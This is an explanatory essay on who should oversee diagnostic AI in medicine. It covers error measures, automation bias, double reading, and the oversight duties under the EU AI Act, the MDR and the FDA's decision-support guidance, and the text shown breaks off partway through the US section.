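# Who should check AI in medical diagnosis: the competence of overseers and the case for two experts or a team

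## What it means to oversee a diagnostic AI

Diagnostic AI is software that takes in a patient's medical data, most often an image, and produces output meant to help with diagnosis, such as a mark on a scan, a score, a list of possible diseases, or a draft report. The software makes mistakes, and for most of these products a clinician is supposed to catch them. This arrangement is usually called human oversight.

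*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor how a system runs and what it produces, and intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law requires it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm rarer or less severe. Because oversight is deliberate, a hospital has to name the person, train them and give them a place in the organisation, which excludes a doctor who merely happens to be in the room. An *overseer* is therefore someone the hospital has assigned to watch over a diagnostic AI, with the power to reject its output or stop its use. A *reviewer* is a clinician who checks the output for an individual patient, and is usually called a *reader* when the material is an image or a slide.

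Oversight can demand more or less of a person. At a minimum, Gaube and colleagues write, the human takes over when the software fails or reaches the limits of what it can do. It is harder to notice a wrong output that looks like any other. It is harder still to reject the wrong outputs and trust the right ones well enough that clinician and software together do better than either would alone.

### What the software leaves for a clinician to do

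The most limited products only mark areas of possible disease on an image. *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), an order from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covers software that marks possible breast lesions, lung nodules and tooth decay. Under the order, the software may not replace a qualified radiologist's review, sort cases by urgency or recommend a diagnosis. The radiologist still reads the whole image, and has to judge whether each mark shows real disease and check the unmarked areas for disease.

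Triage software reorders the queue of scans waiting to be read. According to the FDA's *Product Classification* entry, it flags time-sensitive scans for early review and passes on nothing else from its analysis. A radiologist still reads every scan, so the immediate effect of a missed case is delay. For example, a patient with an unflagged brain haemorrhage waits behind less urgent ones. Gaube and colleagues also warn that clinicians may take the missing flag as reassurance when they open the scan.

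Other products estimate how suspicious a lesion is. The US rule for these, *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* (in the eCFR, the online federal code), leaves diagnosis and treatment decisions to the clinical user. That user has to know how much weight to give a score and combine it with information the software lacked, such as the patient's symptoms or last year's scan. Some products both find and grade lesions, and the American College of Radiology (ACR) lists these as a separate device type.

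Some diagnostic software generates text. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can propose diagnoses from a written case history. In radiology, the manufacturer Aidoc (2026) announced that the FDA had given "breakthrough" status to a product that drafts chest X-ray reports. The status is meant to speed development and review, but it does not permit sale. Aidoc says the clinician keeps final approval, which means judging each sentence of the draft and noticing anything it should have included.

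The most autonomous diagnostic software issues a result without a clinician's review. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that no physician reviews the image at the point of care. The result determines which patients go on to a specialist, and the manufacturer, unusually, accepts contractual liability. For chest X-rays, the company Oxipit holds a CE mark, the European conformity mark for devices, for software that autonomously reports films with no abnormality. British radiation rules still require a human to sign every report, according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026), so hospitals in the United Kingdom cannot use it that way. In a hospital study by Plesner and colleagues, publicised by the Radiological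 Society of North America, software could have reported more than 20% of all chest X-rays on its own, with fewer clinically relevant errors than current practice. Plesner nonetheless wanted a prospective trial before wide use.

### One patient and many patients

Case-level oversight means checking the AI's output for one patient, and system-level oversight means monitoring its performance over many patients. Gaube and colleagues call these the real-time and systemic layers, and add a compliance layer in which regulators and compliance officers enforce laws and contracts. Their example is a head scan, but the same division applies to chest scans.

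Suppose a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss has a chest X-ray. There is a faint shadow behind his heart, but the software classifies the film as normal.

| | Case level | System level |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The radiologist who reports the film | A senior radiologist and a clinical safety officer |
| What they see | The film, the software's result, the request form with his symptoms, any earlier films | Figures over weeks or months: how often the software flags films, where radiologists disagree with it, incident reports, changes after an update |
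| What they can do | Reject the result, report the shadow, advise a CT scan, alert the referring doctor, report the error | Limit the software to certain patients, suspend it, take the fault to the manufacturer, change staff training |
| What they cannot see | Whether the software often misses such shadows | This man's shadow, unless somebody reports it or an audit happens on his film |

Overseeing a diagnostic AI requires both checking individual cases and monitoring overall performance, because each can miss problems that the other catches. A dashboard may show excellent average performance on the day the software misses a patient's tumour. The radiologist who corrects that error has no way of knowing that the misses began when the hospital replaced an X-ray machine. Performance can also decline gradually as patients, equipment or reporting standards change. This is called drift, and a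 person who sees one film at a time will find it hard to notice.

The radiologist in the example both uses the software and oversees it. Gaube and colleagues allow for such double roles but warn about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI output, and a person in both roles feels that pressure directly. Unlike software that analyses only the image, the radiologist can see from the request form that the patient smokes and has symptoms. Nash and colleagues point out that a smoker with these symptoms may need a CT scan even if his X-ray really is normal.

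Autonomous software removes case-level oversight. It also removes a familiar source of system-level evidence, because a hospital can no longer compare the software's result with a radiologist's report on the same film. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report on a random sample of the films the software has cleared. They do not expect voluntary incident reports to fill the gap, because staff report few incidents involving medical devices.

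### Counting the errors

How many errors a reviewer will meet, and of what sort, depends on four measures that are easy to confuse. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, provide figures to work with. They ran a commercial product on 63,083 adult chest X-rays from five British hospital sites over a year. It was a silent trial, meaning that the software ran in the background without affecting care. Scaled down to 1,000 patients and rounded, their results look like this:

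| | Film abnormal | Film normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the film | 458 | 345 | 803 |
| Software clears the film | 12 | 185 | 197 |
| Total | 470 | 530 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of abnormal films that the software flags, here 458 of 470, or 97%. *Specificity* is the share of normal films that it clears, here 185 of 530, or 35%. Calculating either requires knowing which films are truly abnormal, but the reviewer has only the software's result and wants to know how far to trust it. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flags that are right, here 458 of 803, or 57%. The *negative predictive value* is the share of clearances that are right, here 185 of 197, or 94%.

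Predictive values depend heavily on how common the disease is. If only 50 of the 1,000 patients had an abnormal film, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the software would flag about 667 films, of which about 49 would be abnormal. The positive predictive value would drop from 57% to 7%. A hospital can therefore learn very little from "97% sensitivity" in a brochure about how many false alarms its reviewers will have to catch.

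Sensitivity and specificity also trade off against each other. Most such software computes a score and flags everything above a threshold, so lowering the threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms. Nash and colleagues cite studies of autonomous chest X-ray reporting in which a threshold chosen for safety gave a sensitivity above 99% and a specificity between 28% and 67%. IDx-DR had a lower sensitivity, 87.2%, and a higher specificity, 90.7%, in its main trial of 900 patients.

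All of these percentages depend on knowing which films were truly abnormal. Researchers decide this using a *reference standard*, ideally a biopsy or a long enough follow-up. Storey and colleagues compared the software with radiologists' reports, which a language-processing program had labelled, and found 412 labelling errors. After excluding those, experts reviewing the disagreements counted 31 clinically significant misses among all 63,083 films, or about 0.5 per 1,000, far fewer than the 12 per 1,000 in the table. Correction could in principle also raise the number of misses, because when the radiologist and the software both overlook a tumour, a comparison with the radiologist's report scores the film as a success.

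### Clinicians who lean on the software

Researchers use a *reader study* to measure what happens once clinicians see the software's output, which accuracy figures for the software alone cannot show. In these studies, several clinicians judge the same set of cases, typically with and without AI. The FDA's order on marking software lists reader studies among the ways to show that a device improves its readers' performance.

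Dratsch and colleagues ran a variant in which they controlled when the advice was wrong. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. Even very experienced readers rated only 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was correct. Because the AI was simulated, the experiment measures how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, and the drop in accuracy may differ with a real product in a clinic.

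That drop comes from *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Deciding with the machine*, an essay on nursing, separates errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the system gave no alert. Errors of omission are harder to spot afterwards because there is no bad recommendation on record. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical software, puts them in a separate category, which covers clinicians who treat a low score or a missing alert as positive reassurance, as the radiologist with the smoker's film might.

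People can also err in the opposite direction. The nursing essay describes a ward nurse who has had so many false sepsis alerts that she dismisses the next one by reflex. A radiologist who gets 345 false flags for every 1,000 films, as in the table above, might well do the same.

The presence of a human guarantees little oversight. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, argue that automation bias can lead an independent evaluator to merely confirm the machine's output, and that a clinician who lacks the knowledge, authority, time, information or independence to challenge an output cannot meaningfully supervise it. A clinician can lack any of these and still sign the report.

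### Two readers, and what "independent" means

Because one reviewer can be led astray, it is natural to add another. In *double reading*, two readers interpret the same examination. If they disagree, the case is *discordant* and goes to *arbitration*, where a third reader or a consensus meeting settles it. Frost, Dalgleish and colleagues, in the *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting* of 2022, audited a weekly meeting in Bath that reviewed proposed recalls, including those on which both readers agreed. The meeting discussed 395 patients in 18 months and spared 183 of them a recall. However, a meeting of this design can only cancel recalls, so it cannot catch a cancer that both readers missed.

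The value of a second reader depends a good deal on what that reader has already seen. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, second readers who could see the first reader's decision appeared to copy some of the recalls, which then bypassed arbitration, so the two judgements were not fully independent. Independence can also be unclear in practice, because British reporting systems allow second readers to unblind themselves, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*.

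AI adds another conclusion that a reader may or may not have seen, so "independent" can describe three different arrangements:

- A reader blind to the colleague does not know the other reader's conclusion but may have the AI output on screen. If both readers work this way, one wrong suggestion can mislead them both.
- A reader blind to the AI forms a view before seeing its output, but may know what the colleague thought.
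- A reader blind to both has only the patient's images and records to go on.

A claim that two clinicians reviewed a case "independently" is incomplete unless it includes which of them, if either, could see the AI output. Even full blinding does not make their errors statistically independent. Two radiologists with similar training can miss the same faint shadow for the same reason, and the more often reviewers fail on the same cases (their *error correlation*), the less the second one can add. Tambone and colleagues use "epistemic independence" differently, to mean a clinician's capacity to assess an output critically against the evidence and the particular patient, which blinding cannot provide.

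The idea of requiring two experts has several precedents, though none fits diagnostic AI exactly. European breast-screening programmes commonly use two readers, and patients and doctors have long sought second opinions on difficult diagnoses. The European Union's AI Act requires two people to confirm a match in certain uses of biometric identification, but it has no such rule for diagnosis. Double reading developed when both readers were human. A clinician who works with AI already has something like a second reader, whose mistakes may or may not resemble her own, so another clinician would be a third. Whoever introduces the software has to decide who checks its output, what skill that person needs, and which patients need more than one checker.

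## What European law requires of the overseer

Two European laws apply to most diagnostic AI. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017 governs the safety and performance of medical devices, including software, and a separate regulation, the IVDR, does the same for tests on samples such as blood or tissue. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers AI in medicine and many other fields. It divides duties between the *provider*, who develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the *deployer*, who uses the system under its own authority. The provider of diagnostic software is usually the manufacturer and the deployer is usually the hospital, although a hospital that builds its own software can be both. Nearly all European legal requirements for overseers come from the AI Act, and for medical devices they start only in August 2028.

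### Is the software high-risk?

The AI Act's oversight rules cover only high-risk systems. To determine whether a product is high-risk, a hospital must first establish whether it is a medical device, which depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose. Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, count software for disease detection, diagnosis, triage and clinical decision support among medical devices (SaMD stands for "software as a medical device"). Their example, a program that finds clinically significant prostate cancer on MRI scans, is therefore a medical device.

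A general chatbot that a doctor consults about a difficult case is harder to classify, because its maker may never have intended a medical use. A hospital that sets up such a chatbot for diagnosis may become the provider under Article 25 of the AI Act and take on a manufacturer's duties, even though it knows much less about the system than a manufacturer would. The chatbot's maker must then give the hospital documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

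The hospital then has to ask whether the device needs assessment by a *notified body*, an independent organisation that assesses certain products before sale. The MDR sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Shojaei and colleagues explain that devices in class IIa and above need this assessment, which automatically makes an AI device high-risk under the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects the vast majority of AI-enabled devices to fall into this high-risk group, including diagnostic imaging and decision-support software. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the group excludes simple class I devices, which manufacturers certify themselves.

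In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and narrowed the high-risk category slightly. A component that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health. A manufacturer's claim that its triage software serves only efficiency should fail, because such software is usually a device in its own right rather than a component of one, and its failure can delay urgent treatment.

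The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) offer an official interpretation for borderline products, with practical examples. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, and the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (European Commission, 2026). The Commission must also write guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26, which contain the oversight duties.

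### What the software must let a person do

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Manufacturers may build oversight measures into the software, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both.

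Paragraph 4 of the article lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Applied to the radiologist who reports the smoker's chest X-ray, the list means roughly this:

- **Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies.** The radiologist should be able to find out whether the software performs worse on shadows behind the heart.
- **Stay aware of automation bias.** The Act uses this term, and singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, as most diagnostic software does.
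- **Interpret the output correctly.** A result of "normal" may mean only that a score fell below a threshold.
- **Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.** The radiologist must be able to report the shadow although the software classified the film as normal.
- **Intervene or stop the system safely.** In most hospitals this would fall to whoever is responsible for the software across the department, since a radiologist halfway through a list of films can hardly switch it off for everyone.

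These requirements all concern what the software and its documentation make possible. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch, and a manufacturer could try to satisfy the point on automation bias with a warning in the manual. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, simulated AI advice misled experienced radiologists, and a warning might not have helped them much.

The article also does not expressly require a person to look at every result. In the prostate workflow that Shojaei and colleagues analyse, the software sorts scans into confident negatives, less confident negatives and likely cancers. A confident negative becomes the final diagnosis without a radiologist, while all other scans go to one. This kind of triage appeals to departments short of specialists, and Shojaei and colleagues cite a 12.5% cut in radiologists' workload from it. But nobody can override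 a confident negative when the software issues it, which is hard to reconcile with the overseer's power to reject an output "in any particular situation". The manufacturer could reply that the Act requires only proportionate oversight, and that radiologists can check a sample of the cleared scans and suspend the software if they find too many missed cancers. However, the Act also requires stronger oversight for more autonomous systems, and this one is highly autonomous for the patients it clears. Shojaei and colleagues found little guidance on human oversight, so the first answers will probably come from notified bodies as they assess individual products.

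### Whom the hospital must appoint

The second paragraph of Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, is the most important one for a hospital choosing reviewers. It says deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

The article defines none of these words and prescribes no specialty, examination or number of years in practice. Professional bodies such as the European Society of Radiology have begun to fill this gap with their own recommendations. Reading the article together with Article 14 still gives it some content. Competence would have to include whatever a person needs to understand the software's limits and recognise a wrong result, which for a chest X-ray means being able to read chest X-rays. A trainee who needs a consultant's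 permission before contradicting the software lacks authority. Even a good radiologist arguably lacks support if the rota allows only a few seconds for each film. Tambone and colleagues, arguing on ethical grounds, set much the same conditions for meaningful supervision.

Article 26 also requires the hospital to oversee the system as a whole. It must monitor the software according to the instructions for use and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must ensure the data suit the software's purpose, so it should not send children's scans to a product intended for adults. If it has reason to think that the software may endanger patients even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the manufacturer or distributor and the national authority that polices the market. It must also report serious incidents immediately,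 first to the manufacturer. An incident is serious if it leads "directly or indirectly" to death or serious harm to health, so a death from cancer may well qualify if the software missed the tumour and the radiologist then overlooked it.

Hospitals already have a weaker duty under Article 4, on AI literacy, which has applied since February 2025 to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The Omnibus replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development" of literacy, and added that they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The measures must take account of people's existing knowledge and the patients concerned, and must also cover outsiders who operate the system for the hospital, such as a company that reads scans remotely at night.

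The Omnibus did not amend Article 26, which still requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary competence. A hospital could easily misread the Omnibus as permission to relax about its overseers. An hour's online course on how AI works may satisfy Article 4 for a ward receptionist, but it would not make a doctor who rarely reads mammograms competent to oversee mammography software.

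### The two-person rule, and when two reviewers become compulsory

The AI Act requires at least two people to check an AI's output in one case, that of remote biometric identification systems (Article 14(5) and Annex III, point 1(a)). These systems recognise people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing data such as facial features with a database. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

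This rule does not cover diagnosis. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that biometric identification covers only recognition to establish who somebody is. Software that examines a photograph of the retina for diabetic eye disease uses a part of the body that could identify a person, but the hospital knows who the patient is and uses the software to check for disease.

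The rule would also be an incomplete model for medicine, because a radiology department that copied it would still have to decide who may see the AI output and the first person's conclusion. Under the rule, the two people must verify a match that the system has proposed, so both will normally know the AI output. "Separately" suggests that each must reach their own conclusion, but the article does not forbid the second person from seeing what the first decided.

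A manufacturer can nonetheless make two reviewers a legal requirement for diagnosis. Article 14(3)(b) covers oversight measures that the manufacturer identifies and the deployer carries out, which could include having two radiologists read every scan. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe the oversight measures, and Article 26(1) requires the hospital to use the system in line with those instructions. The hospital remains free to organise its own staff, but only "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider" (Article 26(3)). If the instructions require two radiologists, the hospital can choose who they are and whether they work in the same building, but it cannot use only one.

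Manufacturers have a commercial reason to avoid such an instruction, since much diagnostic AI is marketed as saving doctors' time. They are most likely to include one if they tested their software in a service that already used two readers and have no evidence for any other arrangement. Under the amended Article 43, the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements, including Article 14, as part of the device's ordinary assessment. It could therefore object to instructions that assume fewer reviewers than the manufacturer's evidence supports.

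National law can have the same effect. Article 26(3) leaves a deployer's other duties under EU and national law intact. If a country's screening rules require two doctors to read every mammogram, a hospital that buys AI still needs two doctors, even if the instructions for use mention only one. The screening rules may also determine whether the software can count as one of the readers.

### What happens if the hospital removes a reviewer

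The MDR does not expressly require human oversight. Shojaei and colleagues sorted the obligations that apply after a product goes on sale into ten groups and compared the MDR and the AI Act on each. The human oversight obligations came almost entirely from the AI Act, and the nearest counterpart they found in the MDR was part of a general provision on software and electronic systems. The MDR goes further on other matters. Only the MDR requires manufacturers to look for and report statistically significant increases in non-serious incidents, which could expose drift. But the manufacturer carries most of these duties, and the hospital mainly supplies evidence from daily use.

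Even so, the MDR strongly, if indirectly, influences who reviews the output, because a manufacturer has to evaluate its device clinically for a stated *intended purpose*. The AI Act defines the intended purpose to include the specific context and conditions of use, as the manufacturer describes them in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. The MDR's definition also refers to the clinical evaluation. For example, a manufacturer may sell prostate software as an aid for a radiologist who reads every scan, with clinical evidence from radiologists working that way. That evidence describes what radiologist and software achieve together, so it does not establish how safe the software is alone.

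A hospital short of radiologists might decide to file the scans that the software confidently marks as negative without anyone reading them. This workflow looks just like the one that Shojaei and colleagues analyse, and the algorithm could be identical. In their example, however, the manufacturer designed the product for this use and declared it as such, so it would need evidence about the scans that nobody reads. Nobody has produced that evidence for the hospital's version. If the software misses a cancer, there is no longer a radiologist reading the scan who might catch it.

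Once the AI Act's duties apply, a hospital that drops a reviewer the instructions require will breach Article 26. It may also become the system's new provider under Article 25, which applies to an organisation that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. The term covers changes that the original assessment did not foresee and that affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. A hospital that reprograms the software to send out confident negatives automatically comes close to this definition. One that merely tells its radiologists to skip those scans has changed its own procedure but not the system, so a lawyer could argue the point either way. In both cases the hospital can no longer rely on the manufacturer's evidence and would need its own before claiming that the new workflow is safe.

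The manufacturer still bears some responsibility. Article 14 extends to reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a manufacturer can easily foresee that an overstretched department will be tempted to skip normal-looking scans. It ought therefore to consider safeguards, such as programming the software to hold back a report until somebody has opened the images.

Adding a reviewer raises far fewer legal difficulties than removing one. If the instructions require one radiologist, Article 26 does not prohibit the hospital from using two for its riskiest patients.

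The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) is official guidance on how the MDR and the AI Act fit together. It consists of questions and answers from the Medical Device Coordination Group, the committee in which national device authorities work together. Shojaei and colleagues considered it too broad to replace detailed case studies, and it predates the changes of 2026.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

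The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. For medical devices, it postponed the high-risk duties, including Articles 14 and 26, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Until then, a hospital's obligations towards its reviewers come from Article 4, national law, professional rules and the manufacturer's instructions.

Even after that date, much of the software in hospitals may remain outside the high-risk rules. Under the amended Article 111, the rules will not apply to a system that was on the market before 2 August 2028 unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The relevant date is when the manufacturer first sold that type and model. A private clinic could therefore buy a product in 2029 that first went on sale in 2027, and the AI Act would not oblige it to appoint a competent overseer. For systems intended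 for public authorities, the final deadline is 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. Many European hospitals are public, and each will need to find out whether it counts as a public authority. It would also be sensible to ask suppliers when the model first went on sale and which updates they regard as significant.

The Commission can also limit requirements of the AI Act, but only where device law already gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. By 2 August 2027 it must adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, that specify which requirements it will limit for which systems. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object.

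This power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so the Commission could limit the manufacturer's duties under Article 14 but not the hospital's duties under Article 26. Limiting Article 14 would be hard to justify, since Shojaei and colleagues found only a partial counterpart to it in the MDR. They found considerable overlap in the requirements on documentation and performance monitoring, which makes those much better candidates.

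### One regime or two

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), COM(2025) 1023, would make a more radical change. Besides revising the MDR and the IVDR, it would move them from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, which lists product laws. The Act's requirements apply directly under Section A, but only a few of its provisions apply under Section B, and these do not include Article 14 or Article 26.

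Industry has campaigned for such a change for some time. MedTech Europe (2026), the manufacturers' trade association, wants the AI requirements written into the device laws, so that companies avoid overlapping obligations while standards stay high. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), which speaks for the technology industry, supports the move to Section B. Their complaint has some substance, since both laws require risk management, technical documentation, a quality management system and monitoring after sale. Shojaei and colleagues, who have no product to sell, also warn that the overlap can cause duplication, ambiguity and conflict. Gilbert, a commentator interviewed by Medical Device Network, expects a single law to make the process smoother but is unsure when or whether it will come.

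Opponents fear that patients would lose protection. Underwood (2026) reported in April, in *AI Act Updates Risk ‘Consumer Harm’ From Medical Devices*, that European civil society organisations saw a risk of consumer harm. Opponents can also point to the recitals of the Omnibus, which set out the legislators' reasons. The recitals describe the AI Act as a complement to product law that addresses risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and note that manufacturers may fold the additional checks into their existing procedures. On this view, manufacturers could avoid much of the duplication without anything being removed from the Act.

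The Omnibus has already moved machinery to Section B, and the terms of that move show more precisely how the objection applies to the overseer. In exchange, the Commission must write AI requirements into the machinery law, including design requirements such as Article 14 but not Article 26. If medical devices moved on the same terms, manufacturers would still have to build software that a competent person can oversee, but the AI Act would no longer oblige the hospital to appoint one. Industry's case is persuasive for paperwork that manufacturers now do twice, but much weaker for the hospital's duty to choose a competent overseer, because the MDR has no such duty for Article 26 to duplicate.

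The proposal would also put some software into lower risk classes, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026). Under the current AI Act, any product that fell to self-certified class I would no longer be high-risk, so the hospital's duties under Article 26 would no longer apply to that product, even if the MDR stayed in Section A.

Parliament voted for the move by a large majority in March 2026, during the Omnibus negotiations, but the Council insisted on parallel requirements and prevailed, as MedTech Europe acknowledged. The association now regards the revision of the device laws as the place to try again. In June, a report by the Council of the EU (2026) noted that the proposal came without an impact assessment, on the grounds that the key features of existing law would not change. That is hard to reconcile with a proposal that would exempt hospitals from Article 26. The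 member states welcomed the proposal's aims but needed more work before they could agree a position, according to EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report*.

Parliament's health committee adopted its own position later in 2026. *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, from the Romanian outlet Calea Europeană, reports that the committee wants to remove AI requirements that appear in both laws and have the Commission draft rules tailored to medical devices. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and on human oversight of high-risk devices. These could restore, in device law, some of the duties hospitals would no longer have under Article 26.

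## What American and British rules require of the overseer

European law will require hospitals to appoint competent overseers. US device law affects clinicians less directly, through the manufacturer. The FDA reviews a product for a particular use, and the description of that use determines what is left for a human to do. Device law does not cover some diagnostic software, provided that a clinician can review the basis of its recommendations. Britain is still deciding how to change its rules.

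### How the indications for use fix the human role

A device's *indications for use* officially state who may use it, on which patients and for what purpose. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's decision summary for IDx-DR, the autonomous retinal software that the agency authorised in 2018. Under its indications, health care providers may use the software to automatically detect "more than mild" diabetic retinopathy in adults who have diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with one model of camera. "Automatically" means that no specialist has to read the images, and "health care providers" includes family doctors, so their practices can run the test without an eye doctor.

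Software that analyses images in very similar ways can be authorised for quite different uses. Marking software, for example, assists a radiologist, while triage software only sorts scans. Muoio reports in *FDA permits marketing of AI software that autonomously detects diabetic retinopathy* that, a few months before IDx-DR, the FDA authorised Viz.AI, which checks CT images for signs of stroke and highlights those that may need a clinician's attention.

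The evidence a product needs depends on its role. If the software assists a reader, its accuracy alone proves little, because the reader may ignore its correct marks or accept its false ones. Reader studies are needed to measure how well people perform when using it. If the software only sorts scans, it matters most whether urgent ones reach a radiologist sooner.

If the software replaces a human reader, the manufacturer must show that it is accurate on its own when its intended users operate it. The special controls for retinal diagnostic software require figures for sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, with confidence intervals, under the expected conditions of use. The manufacturer must also measure how much the results vary with the operator and the camera, supply a training programme, and test whether the training works.

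The same reasoning applies when a hospital chooses a reviewer, since evidence from radiologists does not show how safely an emergency doctor would use the product alone at night.

### The exemption for decision support

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

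1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an ECG machine.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or makes recommendations to one, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

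Here, "independently" describes a clinician reviewing a recommendation that is already on the screen, not one working blind to the AI. Software that meets all four conditions can reach clinicians without FDA review, and so without indications for use or a trial to support them.

Software that analyses medical images fails the first condition. The FDA counts X-rays, CT scans, pathology slides and skin photographs as medical images, and even pictures taken for another purpose if the software analyses them for a medical one. A radiologist can compare a marked nodule with the scan in seconds, perhaps more easily than a family doctor can check a risk score, but the software still isn't exempt because Congress made the exemption depend on what goes into the software as well as on what a clinician can review.

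The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against a program that takes a radiologist's written findings and proposes a summary, including a specific diagnosis, for a professional to revise and finalise. But a program that analyses the scan itself is regulated as a device. The FDA also accepts a summary of another product's output as medical information, such as a note that detection software has made twelve marks on a scan. An exempt program could therefore rely on a regulated program's marks. If the marks were wrong, the exempt program might repeat the error in its list of diagnoses, and a clinician could easily mistake the repetition for confirmation.

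The exemption matters most for AI that works from text. Software that proposes diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values can qualify if its developer explains the basis for its suggestions well enough. An alarm for sepsis or stroke cannot qualify, because the FDA thinks a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for an urgent recommendation.

### What changed in January 2026

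The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and made a minor correction to the new version on 29 January. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts that critics of the 2022 text, including the senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee, had argued that it imposed conditions with no basis in the statute. The FDA did not seek public comment on the revision. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call this unusual for changes that were more than minor.

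Under the 2022 guidance, software had to offer more than one option to be exempt. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reads the new guidance as allowing exempt software to give a single recommendation. Under the FDA's more cautious wording, a specific diagnostic output still fails the third condition, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The guidance is not binding, and the FDA could reverse this policy without a new law.

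This change makes the reviewer's job harder because a single diagnosis mostly encourages agreement, without the comparison that a list of five would encourage. The FDA's example permits a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", but if the software has wrongly discarded the correct diagnosis, the clinician will have to think of it unprompted.

The revision also lets some software calculate risk scores without being regulated as a device. Such software may estimate a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Software that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours is still regulated.

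The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software*, in 2022 the FDA treated urgency and the level of automation as part of the third condition. Both now come under the fourth. Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA's only citation on automation bias is an aeronautics paper from 2004. That paper is weak support, but the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues is better evidence for the concern. The experiment also implies that excluding urgent uses from the exemption will leave much automation bias unaddressed, since reading mammograms is not usually urgent.

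### A clinician who can review may not

The fourth condition mainly concerns the information developers provide. The FDA recommends that they state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the data it needs. They should also explain in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and the output should show when an individual patient's data are missing or unexpected.

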